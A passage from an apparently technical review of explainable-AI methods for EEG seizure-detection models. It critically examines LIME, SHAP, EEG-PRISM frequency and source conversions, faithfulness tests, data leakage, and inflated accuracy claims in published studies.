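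Fixing the random seed makes every LIME run identical, but it hides the instability, since another seed could still give a different answer. Repeating the analysis with different seeds is better because it shows how much the scores vary. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each patient, and a clinician could use the spread of those runs to decide which scores to ignore. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes the instability as a limit on LIME's suitability for high-stakes clinical decisions.

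Even a stable LIME explanation may disagree with other methods. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* compared the top features from SHAP and LIME and found an average overlap (shared features divided by all features on either list) of 0.239. At that overlap, two lists of equal length would share about 39% of their features. The study interprets this as evidence that the rankings reflect stable physiology, which is too favorable a reading given the low overlap. Many EEG features measure nearly the same thing, so the two methods may have picked different features that carry similar information, but a clinician who saw both lists would still reasonably ask which one to believe.

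*EEG-Xplain* found that LIME's agreement with other methods on the top channels depended on the model. It averaged channel scores over 100 correctly classified recordings of healthy people from a depression dataset. For one large pretrained model, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all had the same top five channels. For another, LIME shared four of its top five with SHAP and none with integrated gradients.

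### Averaging the maps

Averaging many explanations can reduce the random variation. Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026), in *Aggregating XAI-based explanations*, tried this on EEG from 35 people with Alzheimer's disease and 28 without it. Their convolutional network classified each 30-second recording using an image that showed power by channel and frequency. They trained seven versions of the network, each tested on different people. The mean accuracy was 85.6%, and they used the best version, which reached 95.8%, for most of the analysis.

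LIME's switches each controlled one channel in one half-hertz band, which makes 1,007 switches. The researchers used 2,000 altered copies per recording, or about two for every coefficient, so it isn't surprising that the individual maps varied widely. They then averaged the maps for each diagnosis, giving more weight to recordings that the network classified confidently:

G(u, v) = Σ pᵢLᵢ(u, v) / Σ pᵢ

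Here Lᵢ is the LIME map of recording i, u and v are positions on the map, and pᵢ is the probability the network assigned to the recording's correct class.

Halving the number of copies to 1,000 hardly changed the averaged maps, which correlated at 0.98 or more with the originals. Patch size mattered much more. Larger patches reduced the correlation to about 0.80, and smaller ones reduced it to 0.46 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.42 for the healthy group. The original patches were five rows of the image high and fitted the channels exactly, whereas the larger ones were seven rows high and must have cut across channels. Averaging removes the noise from random sampling, but not any effects of the segmentation or the replacement value, because these recur in every map.

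LIME maps from the seven networks had an average correlation of 0.70 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.52 for the healthy group, both higher than for SHAP or Grad-CAM in the same study. However, any two of the networks shared five sixths of their training data, so they would tend to produce similar maps anyway.

The approach has limited use for a seizure alarm, because an average can't explain a particular recording. In epilepsy, it would also blend patients whose seizures start on the left with those whose seizures start on the right. Averaging repeated runs on the same window would reduce sampling noise while still explaining that window. Rejer and colleagues present their method as a source of hypotheses for research and did not test the maps with clinicians.

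### Two epilepsy studies

Jridi, Belwafi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Driven EEG Channel Selection for Accurate and Interpretable Epilepsy Diagnosis*, used LIME to decide which electrodes to keep. Their data came from a hospital in Guinea-Bissau, where researchers had recorded people with and without epilepsy for five minutes with a 14-channel wireless headset. The task was to tell the two groups apart, not to detect or predict seizures. The main feature was kurtosis, a measure of how often a signal takes extreme values.

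LIME scored each channel's influence on the "epileptic" and "normal" outputs, and a selection rule reduced the 14 channels to eight. The best accuracy was 74.19% on the raw signals, 98.34% after cleaning and 99.76% after channel selection, so nearly all of the improvement came from cleaning the signal. Oddly, the rule dropped electrode F4 because its weight was too small, although Jridi and colleagues single it out as the electrode that most raised the probability of "normal".

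The accuracy figures also need caution. In one validation test, the researchers left out a single stretch of EEG at a time, so the training data could include other stretches from the same person. On ten separate recordings, accuracy ranged from 78.43% to 100% for those with epilepsy. The researchers also claim that using eight electrodes cut set-up time by 43%, but this appears to be the share of electrodes removed (six of 14), not a measured time.

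The study did not measure clinicians' confidence, although its abstract states that explainability "enhances" it. A selection algorithm used the LIME scores, and the paper describes no evaluation in which a neurologist saw them. The eight channels may still be useful for clinics with little equipment, but only a comparison with random selections of channels would show how much LIME contributed, as with the SHAP ranking.

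*Explainable Fuzzy Deep Learning for Prediction of Epileptic Seizures Using EEG* (Khan, Umar and colleagues, 2024) applied both LIME and SHAP to a fuzzy neural network. Fuzzy systems let a value belong partly to several categories, so theta power can be 70% "high" and 30% "medium". Despite the title, the abstract describes seizure detection rather than prediction, because the model labels EEG "normal" or "abnormal" and has no preictal class. The network reached 92.57% accuracy. It identified 94% of the abnormal examples, and 11% of the examples it labelled abnormal were normal.

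LIME and SHAP explained how the input features influenced these labels. They significantly enhanced the model's interpretability, according to the abstract, which gives no measure of interpretability and mentions no clinician who used the explanations. For actual seizure prediction, Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, showed ten clinicians the segments that LIME highlighted, but the clinicians found no pattern in them.

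## Turning scores for samples and electrodes into frequency bands and brain regions

A highlighted segment shows a neurologist which part of the EEG influenced a model's prediction, but not which rhythm the model responded to. Neurologists read an EEG largely by its rhythms, how they change and where on the head they appear. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society defines a seizure on the EEG as either epileptiform discharges averaging more than 2.5 a second for at least 10 seconds, or a pattern that lasts at least 10 seconds and clearly evolves (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025, *Seminar in Epileptology*). An evolving pattern changes at least twice in succession in frequency (by at least 0.5 Hz each time, in the same direction), shape or location.

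Clinicians interpret an EEG rhythm by both its frequency and its location. Activity around 10 Hz over the back of the head is normal in a relaxed adult with closed eyes, whereas a regular 5–9 Hz rhythm low over the temporal lobe during a seizure suggests that the seizure began in the hippocampus. If a model reads raw EEG at 200 samples a second, the explanation method assigns each electrode a score every 5 milliseconds. A single sample has no frequency, since one cycle of a 5 Hz rhythm spans 40 samples.

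### EEG foundation models

The mismatch matters more now that many new EEG models are foundation models, which usually read the raw signal. Developers train such a model on thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings, often by hiding parts of the signal and making the network fill them in. They then use a smaller set of labelled examples to adapt it to a task such as seizure detection.

Foundation models have brought only a modest gain in accuracy so far. *Beyond Accuracy* tested six of them on ten tasks. The best averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) of 70.7%, against 64.7% for EEGNet, a conventional network with about 3,400 parameters. In the attribution maps for seizures from the Siena collection, CBraMod was the only foundation model to concentrate relevance over the temporal electrodes. The other maps were diffuse, which could mean that the models used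 activity from the whole head or that activity from one source reached many electrodes.

Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to LaBraM, another foundation model, using special rules for transformers. When they trained it to detect heartbeats in EEG, relevance was concentrated at the electrode closest to the heart, as expected. In a task about moving or imagining moving the left or right fist, versions that failed on new people relied heavily on electrodes near the eyes, possibly because the cue appeared on one side of the screen. But the maps sometimes changed sign between training runs, and some were ambiguous even to the researchers. They suggest converting the scores into frequencies for experts who usually read EEG that way.

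### Converting the scores

In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) describe a way to score frequencies instead of samples without retraining the model. A virtual inspection layer adds two steps in front of the model. The first converts the signal into another form, such as frequencies, and the second converts it back, so the model receives its usual input and gives its usual output. An explanation method can then score the signal between the two steps, while it is in the converted form.

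Shama and colleagues built EEG-PRISM on this idea and extended it to sources inside the brain. Suppose the recorded values x are weighted sums of some components z, so that x = Wz. If Aⱼ is the score of recorded value j, the score of component i is:

Sᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Aⱼ / xⱼ

The ratio Aⱼ / xⱼ is the score per unit of recorded signal, and Wⱼᵢzᵢ is the amount of that signal from component i. Their product is the component's share of the score, and the sum adds these shares over all recorded values.

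For example, x = (3, 1) is the sum of a shared part, (2, 2), and a difference part, (1, −1). If the model uses only the first value, the scores might be (3, 0), which is 1 and 0 per unit of signal. The shared part then gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2 and the difference part gets 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, so the total is still 3.

The conversion is more useful when a model responds to the difference between electrodes. If the model subtracts the second electrode's value from the first, and the values are 3 and 1, gradient times input gives scores of 3 and −1, which look like evidence for and against a seizure. The formula converts these scores to 0 for the part the electrodes share and 2 for the difference between them, which is what the model computes.

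Dividing by xⱼ can split the score wrongly, though, when xⱼ is at or near zero. If the same model receives x = (2, 0), the shared part and the difference are both 1, and only the difference affects the output of 2. The second value has a score of zero, so its ratio is 0/0, which Vielhaben and colleagues set to zero. The formula then gives each component a score of 1, which adds up to the correct total, but the shared part should get 0 and the difference 2. Real EEG is seldom exactly zero, but it crosses zero many times a second, and near those crossings the small constant that software adds to the denominator can cause a milder form of the same error.

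The formula also doesn't work for every kind of score. In the two-channel example, the left channel is 2 and the right is 1, so the shared part is 1.5 and the difference is 0.5. The model adds the two sides, so the difference has no effect on its output. Converting the integrated gradients, 4/3 and 2/3, correctly gives 2 for the shared part and 0 for the difference. Converting the exact Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5, wrongly gives 1.875 and 0.125. EEG-PRISM therefore covers methods that pass scores back through the network, including DeepSHAP, but not KernelSHAP or LIME.

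To score rhythms with those methods, software has to remove the rhythms and rerun the model. *EEG-Xplain* measures the importance of frequency bands by altering them in this way. A strong band can look important simply because removing it changes the signal more. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how activity inside EEG models responded to such edits. Removing the 8–12 Hz band had 7.33 times the effect of removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. When they matched the edits by how much each changed the signal, the ratio fell to 1.42.

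Another option is to learn which frequency bands a model's predictions depend on. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes one such method, FLEXtime, which gives readable bands but assumes that the signal's frequencies stay constant. This assumption is a poor fit for seizures, which neurologists recognise partly by their changing frequency.

### Scores for frequencies

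For frequencies, the components z come from the Fourier transform, which splits each channel into sine and cosine waves. The conversion is exactly reversible, so the total score stays the same. EEG-PRISM adds the sine and cosine scores at each frequency, then averages over the channels, so the final spectrum doesn't show which electrode a rhythm came from.

It doesn't show timing within the window either. EEG-PRISM's seizure detectors use 2-second windows, which can separate frequencies 0.5 Hz apart. That is just enough to detect the smallest frequency change that counts as evolution, but a seizure pattern must last at least 10 seconds, or five windows, so a clinician would need to see the spectra of successive windows side by side.

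Vielhaben and colleagues also derived a version that scores time and frequency together, though less precisely. They tested it on artificial signals in which they knew which four frequencies mattered. With one transform of the whole signal, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies. That share dropped to 80% with windows half as long as the signal and to 36% with windows a tenth as long. Shorter windows show more precisely when something happened but less precisely at what frequency.

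Frequency scores can reveal shortcuts that are hard to see on a coloured trace. Vielhaben and colleagues examined a network that classified heartbeats with 95.3% accuracy. On the trace of a normal beat, relevance appeared to follow the sharp main peak, which a cardiologist would also use. When they converted the scores to frequencies, much of the relevance belonged to frequency zero, the signal's average level, which was the top-scoring component in 44.3% of test beats. A seizure detector that relied on mains hum should be similarly easy to spot from a narrow peak in its frequency scores at 50 or 60 Hz.

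### Scores for places in the brain

For brain maps, the components z are sources of activity inside the brain. A forward model supplies the weights W by calculating how strongly each source affects each electrode. Finding z is harder, because the hospital recordings used to test EEG-PRISM have 19 electrodes and the method includes 5,524 possible sources, so countless combinations of sources would produce the same readings. Shama and colleagues chose among them with sLORETA, a standard source-localisation method, and used a template brain instead of each patient's own.

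Any error in the estimated sources carries over into their scores. Suppose an electrode records 4 and has a score of 4, and two sources in the brain affect it equally. If the first source produced all of the activity but the software estimates 2 from each, both sources get a score of 2, even though the second was inactive.

Shama and colleagues show that the error in the scores is at most proportional to the error in the sources. But the constant of proportionality includes the ratio Aⱼ / xⱼ, so it can be large where the score is high and the voltage is small. Source-localisation methods also accept a less exact fit to the recording to make their estimates more stable. As a result, the converted scores may not add up to the original total, whereas scores converted to frequencies do.

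### Simulated recordings

Shama and colleagues first tested EEG-PRISM on 400 simulated recordings. Each contained a source at a random place in the brain, oscillating in one of four frequency ranges. Five networks all learned to identify the range almost perfectly. The highest-scoring frequency band was correct in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and explanation method.

To test the brain maps, the researchers took the centre of the highest-scoring 5% of locations and checked which of five regions it fell in. It fell in the correct region in 60% to 69% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, and was about 3 cm from the true source on average. They generated the recordings with one head model and analysed them with another, which makes the test more realistic.

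The results show that the conversion works when the signal is simple, but they don't show how much the networks' scores contributed. A plain power spectrum would probably have identified the band, and sLORETA alone might have located the source about as well. Shama and colleagues report neither comparison. The sLORETA comparison would be especially useful because the source's location was irrelevant to the networks' task.

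### Delta and theta in 124 patients

The test on real seizures used recordings from 124 patients in the Temple University corpus (TUSZ) whose seizures began in one part of the brain. The same five types of network learned to separate 18,603 seizure windows from 39,123 non-seizure windows. Their accuracy was 86% to 88%, compared with 68% for labelling every window "no seizure". Shama and colleagues then computed integrated gradients and converted them with EEG-PRISM.

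In correctly detected seizure windows, delta and theta scored highest, and theta came first in three of the five models. The clinical notes mentioned theta for 43% of patients and delta for 35%, compared with 12% for alpha and 11% for beta. This agreement between the scores and the notes is encouraging but limited to slower activity. The researchers had filtered out everything above 30 Hz, so the low scores for gamma don't show that it is unimportant in seizures.

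The strength of slow activity could also explain the result. EEG power generally falls as frequency rises, and the formula tends to give strong components large scores, much as integrated gradients does with tall discharges. Comparing each score with the band's power in the same window would help show how much of the score reflects the band's strength and how much reflects the model's sensitivity to it.

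Pretraining may add to this tendency. *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* attributes some weaknesses of these models to being trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal. The EEG background has no regular rhythm and is much stronger than the oscillations, so a network can remove most of its error by reproducing the background. Pretraining can't fully explain the Temple result, because two of the five networks had no pretraining and also gave high scores to slow activity.

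Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, tested whether seizure detectors respond specifically to seizure rhythms. They took seizure-free windows from the Siena collection and added either a rhythm that slowed from 10 to 3 Hz, as in a seizure, or pink noise of the same power, which is strongest at low frequencies but has no rhythm. In a detector based on the foundation model LaBraM, the rhythm raised the predicted seizure probability by 0.13 and the noise by 0.12. In a detector based on another foundation model, REVE, the rhythm raised it by 0.11 and the noise lowered it by 0.05.

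A frequency map could well highlight delta and theta for both signals, so a clinician might not know from the map whether LaBraM had responded to a seizure pattern or to noise. Shama and colleagues' version of LaBraM may behave differently because they retrained the whole network, whereas Avramidis and colleagues trained only a final classifier on top of the model.

Frequency bands carry much of the information needed to detect seizures. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compared foundation models with a simple classifier that used only band power. On the Siena data, the simple classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.881, almost the same as LaBraM's 0.889. Another foundation model, CSBrain, reached 0.955, so it probably used information that a list of five bands would miss.

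### Where the seizure began

Shama and colleagues also tested whether the brain maps matched the onset region in the clinical notes. They added up the positive scores in each of five regions over the first 30 seconds of each seizure and took the region with the highest total as the predicted onset. On average, the five models' predictions matched the notes about 50% of the time.

The five regions were not equally common. According to the notes, the onset was in the right posterior region in 45 of the 124 patients, so always choosing that region would be correct for 36% of them. The maps do better than this, but by a much smaller margin than over the 20% expected by chance if the regions were equally common. The comparison is approximate because some patients had more recordings than others.

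The notes are also an imperfect standard. Shama and Venkataraman (2024), in *BUNDL*, put agreement between clinicians interpreting EEG at around 60%, although that figure isn't specific to onset regions. Some of the maps' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the notes. Mistakes in the notes are less likely to explain why some maps confuse the left and right hemispheres, which would be about the worst error for a surgeon. Shama and colleagues suggest that this confusion may result from the strong connections between the hemispheres.

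Even a perfectly faithful map could highlight a different place from the true onset, because the networks learned to recognise seizures, not to find where they start. A seizure can spread widely within 30 seconds, and if it is easiest to recognise after reaching the other hemisphere, a faithful map should highlight that hemisphere.

The anatomy in the map comes from the forward model, and the network may make little use of electrode positions. Avramidis and colleagues shuffled LaBraM's position labels in an imagined-movement task. LaBraM's internal representation changed greatly, but its accuracy fell only from 35.4% to 34.3%, where chance was 25%. REVE's accuracy fell more, from 45.5% to 34.0%. If LaBraM treats seizures the same way, a bright left temporal lobe would show where the signal came from, but not that the network used that location.

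Shama and colleagues suggest using the maps to plan epilepsy surgery, but no clinician used them in the study. Their models detect seizures rather than predict them. If a model predicted a seizure, clinical notes could show where the seizure eventually began, but not whether the activity that triggered the alarm came from the same place.

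## Tests of whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation can match what a neurologist expects without matching what the model computes. For example, software that ignored the model and coloured an EEG by its voltage would highlight every tall spike, and many readers would find the map convincing. The map would be plausible, because it agrees with what experts expect, but not faithful, because it would look the same for any model, including one that responds only to mains hum.

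Most published maps have been checked only for plausibility. *Signal or noise?*, a study of electrocardiograms, notes that researchers rarely evaluate attribution methods beyond a few illustrative examples, and so assume that explanations that look right are trustworthy. Conversely, a faithful map of a bad model may look absurd, and a clinician who dismisses it as broken would be ignoring good evidence about the model.

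Researchers test faithfulness mainly by randomising the model's weights, by simulating EEG in which they know the right answer, and by deleting the highlighted parts of a recording.

### Randomising the model

The randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't have described what the model learned. A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

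In the two-channel example, f = max(0, a + b − 1), with *a* = 2 on the left and *b* = 1 on the right. Both inputs have a weight of 1. Replacing these weights with random values of 0.5 and 1.5 changes gradient times input from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5), so the right side now scores higher. But with random weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the scores are (2.4, 0.8) and the left side still scores higher. A single random draw therefore proves little, because the method multiplies by the input and some of the input's pattern survives. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues showing that similarity scores can stay deceptively high for similar reasons.

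Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, ran both tests on 12 methods. Randomising the weights or the labels made little difference to plain gradient maps, the most common kind in the EEG studies they reviewed. It clearly changed the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient times input, DeepLIFT (the technique behind DeepSHAP) and Grad-CAM, as it should.

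The failure of plain gradients is surprising because Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the test, had found that only plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed it on photographs. The outcome evidently depends on the network and the data, so a method that passes on one seizure detector may fail on another.

### Simulated EEG with a known answer

Nobody can label which samples of a real EEG a model ought to use. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes by placing sources in a model of the head and adding noise at five levels. They trained networks on three tasks:

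- **Timing:** four classes of brief wave, which differed in when the wave came, its direction or its source.
- **Frequency:** a burst of activity in one of four frequency bands.
- **Location:** a source in the left or the right hemisphere.

The networks were at least 98% accurate with the least noise. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 74% for timing and 42% for frequency, where chance was 25%, and to 72% for location, where chance was 50%.

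For timing and frequency, the researchers measured how much of a map's total relevance fell where they had put the signal. If a wave lasts 100 milliseconds in a one-second segment, a map that spreads its relevance evenly over the segment scores 0.1, and one that puts 60% of it on the wave scores 0.6. DeepLIFT scored highest on both tasks, closely followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input. Grad-CAM was among the worst because its maps are too coarse in time. It was among the best at location, but its performance dropped faster than the other methods' did as noise increased, which is a drawback for scalp recordings of seizures.

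Plain gradients located the frequency bursts and the relevant channels well, even though their maps hardly depended on what the network had learned, so a map can apparently highlight the right features without being faithful to the network.

The researchers recommend DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, which seems sensible for networks like theirs. The successes of the top three methods aren't all independent, though, because layer-wise relevance propagation often gives nearly the same scores as gradient times input. The comparison also left out LIME and every version of SHAP, so DeepLIFT's result supports DeepSHAP only indirectly.

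Tests on simulated recordings, including those used for EEG-PRISM, have a deeper limit because researchers know where they put the signal but not which parts of the recording the network uses. A network might recognise a wave at 60 milliseconds partly from the absence of one at 900. A faithful map would then mark the later stretch too, and the test would count that as an error. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, raise the related objection that a well-trained model may need only a fraction of the features that the simulation marks as correct.

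### Deleting the highlighted parts

Deletion tests work on real recordings. Software ranks the parts of a window by attribution score, deletes the highest-ranked part, runs the model again, and continues down the list. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall faster than it does when the software deletes parts in random order. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [F(0) − F(k)]

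F(k) is the model's output after k deletions, and K is the number of deletions. In the two-channel example, deleting the left side first takes the score from 2 to 0 and it stays there, so the drops are 2 and 2 and the AOPC is 2. Deleting the right side first takes the score from 2 to 1 and then to 0, so the drops are 1 and 2 and the AOPC is 1.5. The ranking with the left side on top is better because its AOPC is higher.

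However, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP all rank the left above the right, with scores of (2, 1), (4/3, 2/3) and (1.5, 0.5). All three get an AOPC of 2. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the left mattered twice or three times as much as the right.

On real EEG, deleting the inputs that the better explanation methods rank highest affects the model more than deleting random inputs. *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms* removed the five channels that Gradient-SHAP ranked highest, and the predicted probability fell by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for five random channels. In *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*, a study of emotion recognition, accuracy fell fastest when deletion followed the rankings from layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated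 gradients and DeepLIFT, and more slowly with plain gradients.

The emotion study also deleted features by their average relevance in the training data instead of their relevance in the individual window. This worked much less well, and for whole frequency bands it was sometimes no better than deleting them at random. The result supports the doubts about using averaged rankings to explain a single alarm.

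Deletion tests have the same weakness as SHAP and LIME because they too must replace the deleted signal with something. Šimić and colleagues tried 23 replacements on five time-series datasets and five types of network. With an unsuitable replacement, the predicted probability could fall from 1 to 0 after one or two deletions, no matter which parts they deleted. That fall alone would look like proof of an excellent explanation. To detect this, they repeat the test, starting with the parts the explanation ranks least relevant. If the output falls just as quickly, the replacement is causing the fall. No replacement was best in every case, but zeros and the signal's mean were reasonable defaults.

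In a deletion test of 12 explanation methods, two of the most popular, KernelSHAP and LIME, finished near the bottom, though ahead of random scores. Feature ablation came first, but it has an obvious advantage in such a test because it scores each part of the input by deleting it. In a further example, a network used a wrist accelerometer to tell epileptic seizures from walking, running and sawing. Gradient times input came first, and KernelSHAP's map was very noisy.

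KernelSHAP and LIME do better when they have fewer scores to estimate. *EEG-Xplain* masked one whole channel at a time and compared the drop in output with each method's channel ranking, averaged over 100 recordings of healthy people. For the foundation model CBraMod, the rank correlation was 0.96 for KernelSHAP and 0.95 for LIME, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients and −0.34 for Grad-CAM. So the poor result on raw time points is not a reason to reject seizure studies that compute one SHAP or LIME score per electrode, although an average over 100 recordings can hide errors in individual ones.

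Two other foundation models, LaBraM and BIOT, mostly showed no significant correlation when they classified hospital EEG as normal or abnormal. *EEG-Xplain* suggests that the models may not have learned meaningful spatial patterns. This is a weak defence of the explanations, because a faithful explanation should describe a poor model as accurately as a good one, and clinicians need faithful explanations most when the model is unreliable.

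### Disagreement between methods

Comparing explanation methods on the same model is easier than testing whether they are faithful, and the results vary widely. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used EEG from 70 people with depression and 70 without. The network correctly classified 91% of people it had not trained on. The study then used each method to rank the 19 electrodes and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of electrode pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

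| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order, of 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | about 6 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation | 0.89 | about 9 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | about 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each other method | 0.36 to 0.44 | about 48 to 55 |

The agreement of 0.93 with integrated gradients is limited evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the study supplemented Grad-CAM with gradient times input, a closely related method. The agreement with permutation is stronger evidence, because permutation shuffles one channel at a time and doesn't use gradients.

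DeepSHAP may have disagreed because it measured contributions against 40 real recordings, whereas integrated gradients started from a zero signal or from noise, so the methods were partly measuring different things. Another possible cause is that the study applied integrated gradients only to correctly classified positive examples but reports no such restriction for DeepSHAP. A clinician who saw only one of these maps could not have known that another reasonable method ordered nearly a third of the pairs differently.

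A deletion test can help choose between conflicting maps. For EEGMamba, another foundation model, integrated gradients agreed poorly with the other methods on healthy people's recordings, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. In the masking test in *EEG-Xplain*, integrated gradients scored 0.53 and occlusion 0.91, so occlusion was the more faithful method for that model. Agreement between methods is a poor way to choose on its own, because several of them multiply by the input and could all overrate the same high-amplitude wave.

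### SHAP and LIME scores against 56 EEG features

Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues examined whether the electrodes that SHAP and LIME score highly during a seizure also stand out in conventional measurements of the signal. They trained a separate small convolutional network for each patient on raw two-second windows and always tested it on a held-out recording. The test sets had equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows, so chance performance was 0.5.

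| Dataset | Patients or cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 24 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Siena | 10 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| TUSZ | 21 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

SHAP and LIME gave each channel one score per seizure window. For the same channels, the researchers computed 14 features, including standard deviation, peak frequency and sample entropy (a measure of irregularity). They did this for the full signal and three frequency ranges, giving 56 features. For each patient, they then calculated the rank correlation between each feature and the scores.

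Most of the correlations were negligible (below 0.3 in size) or low (0.3 to 0.5) on the study's scale. The 55 patients, 56 features and two methods gave about 6,000 coefficients, but only five patients had any above 0.5. The highest was 0.71, between SHAP scores and the standard deviation of the beta range, in a TUSZ patient whose network was 96% accurate. But a Siena patient whose network was only 54% accurate also had a correlation of 0.55. The leading features in all five patients measure roughly the same thing, the size of the signal.

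The explanations may have failed. Both methods hide channels by inserting artificial signals and can divide credit arbitrarily among neighbouring electrodes, and LIME's scores can change from run to run. If these problems made the scores mostly noise, the scores would not correlate with anything.

The scores may instead have been right, and the network may have used something that the features don't capture. A rhythm that slows down over two seconds, or a delay between two electrodes, would hardly show up in 14 summary numbers per channel. Rank correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. If amplitudes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 get scores of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, although amplitude completely determines the score.

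The study's result is even harder to interpret because each coefficient appears to cover all of a patient's channels at once. If a detector used only the amplitude at one of 18 electrodes, a perfectly faithful explanation would give the other 17 a score of zero. If amplitudes also varied independently and over the same range at every electrode, the correlation between amplitude and score would be about 0.01. The study's method would class that relationship as negligible, even though amplitude is the feature the detector uses and the explanation is correct.

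The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that SHAP and LIME failed, but they do count against the common hope that high scores will point clinicians to familiar signs of a seizure. A deletion test on the same networks would help show whether the problem lies with the explanations or the features. If removing the top-scored channels lowered the seizure score much more than removing random ones, the explanations would be faithful to the model and the features would be at fault. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues recommend trying other networks and nonlinear measures, and involving clinicians in the evaluation.

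### Data leakage

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if the model has learned the wrong thing. A common cause is data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. Windows from one EEG recording resemble each other far more than they resemble windows from other people. If researchers shuffle all the windows and split them at random, windows from the same recording end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising the recording.

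Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a published network twice to detect seizures in the Siena data, once with windows split at random and once with each patient's data kept entirely in either training or testing. The random split strongly overestimated performance on new patients. Most of the 63 deep learning studies they surveyed, on epilepsy and other brain disorders, had split their data by window. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, models based on spectral features lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when the data were split by child instead of by window.

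A seizure predictor built for one patient has to train on that patient's data, which is legitimate as long as all the windows around a given seizure go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the explanation may describe a shortcut. Suppose an electrode over the right temporal lobe was working loose during the hour before one seizure. The network learns the drift, SHAP highlights the electrode, and a neurologist who knows that the patient has right temporal epilepsy takes this as confirmation of her diagnosis. The map would also pass the randomisation and deletion tests, because the network does depend on that electrode, so only a test on a different seizure would expose the problem.

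Splitting the data by patient doesn't remove every shortcut. To balance the classes, Brookshire and colleagues took their non-seizure windows from the beginning of each patient's recordings. Anything that changes during a recording, such as drowsiness or drying electrode gel, could therefore help a model separate the classes, even in new patients.

### The study reporting 99.51%

In *Explainable AI for Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, Talukder, Mondal and colleagues (2024) report 99.51% accuracy for a model made of many randomised decision trees, which they explained with SHAP and LIME. Despite the title, they describe the task in their abstract as classifying epileptic seizures and mention no preictal class or warning time there, so the figure is best read as a result for detection.

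The "Epileptic Seizure (ERS) dataset" named in the abstract is probably the Epileptic Seizure Recognition dataset, a popular repackaging of the Bonn recordings that cuts each of the 500 snippets into 23 one-second pieces. If so, for a typical test piece, a random 80:20 split would put about 18 of the other 22 pieces from the same snippet in the training data. The Bonn recordings also have no preictal class, so no model could learn to predict seizures from them.

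The order of the steps is a problem whatever the source. Talukder and colleagues list cleaning, outlier management, merging and oversampling, and only "after that" the split into training and test sets. Oversampling adds examples of the rarer class, often by copying existing ones. A fifth of the pieces in the Bonn-based dataset are seizures, so balancing the two classes by copying would leave four copies of each seizure piece. If 20% of the data then goes to the test set, the chance that a test copy has at least one identical twin in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Fully grown decision trees classify an exact copy of a training example correctly almost by definition. Some oversampling methods blend similar examples instead, which still leaks information between the two sets, but less directly.

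These problems also affect the SHAP and LIME results. If the trees succeeded by matching near-duplicates, the scores show which variables helped match them. In the Bonn-based dataset, each variable is the voltage at a fixed position within a one-second piece, and the pieces start at arbitrary moments. A high score for the 45th voltage would mean nothing to a neurologist, because the same part of a seizure could just as easily have fallen at the 120th.

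## Interviews with clinicians about explained seizure predictions

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, so they can't show whether a clinician can use it. To study this question, Pinto and colleagues explained three seizure predictors in several ways and asked data scientists and clinicians what they thought of the results. The LIME segments in which ten clinicians found no pattern were part of this study. Pinto's doctoral thesis, *Towards the Interpretation of Machine Learning Seizure Prediction Models* (2022), gives a longer account of the same interviews.

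### Three models for 40 patients

The recordings came from 40 people in the EPILEPSIAE collection who had temporal lobe epilepsy that medication did not control. For each patient, the researchers trained the models on the first three seizures and tested them on the later ones, which totaled 104 across all patients.

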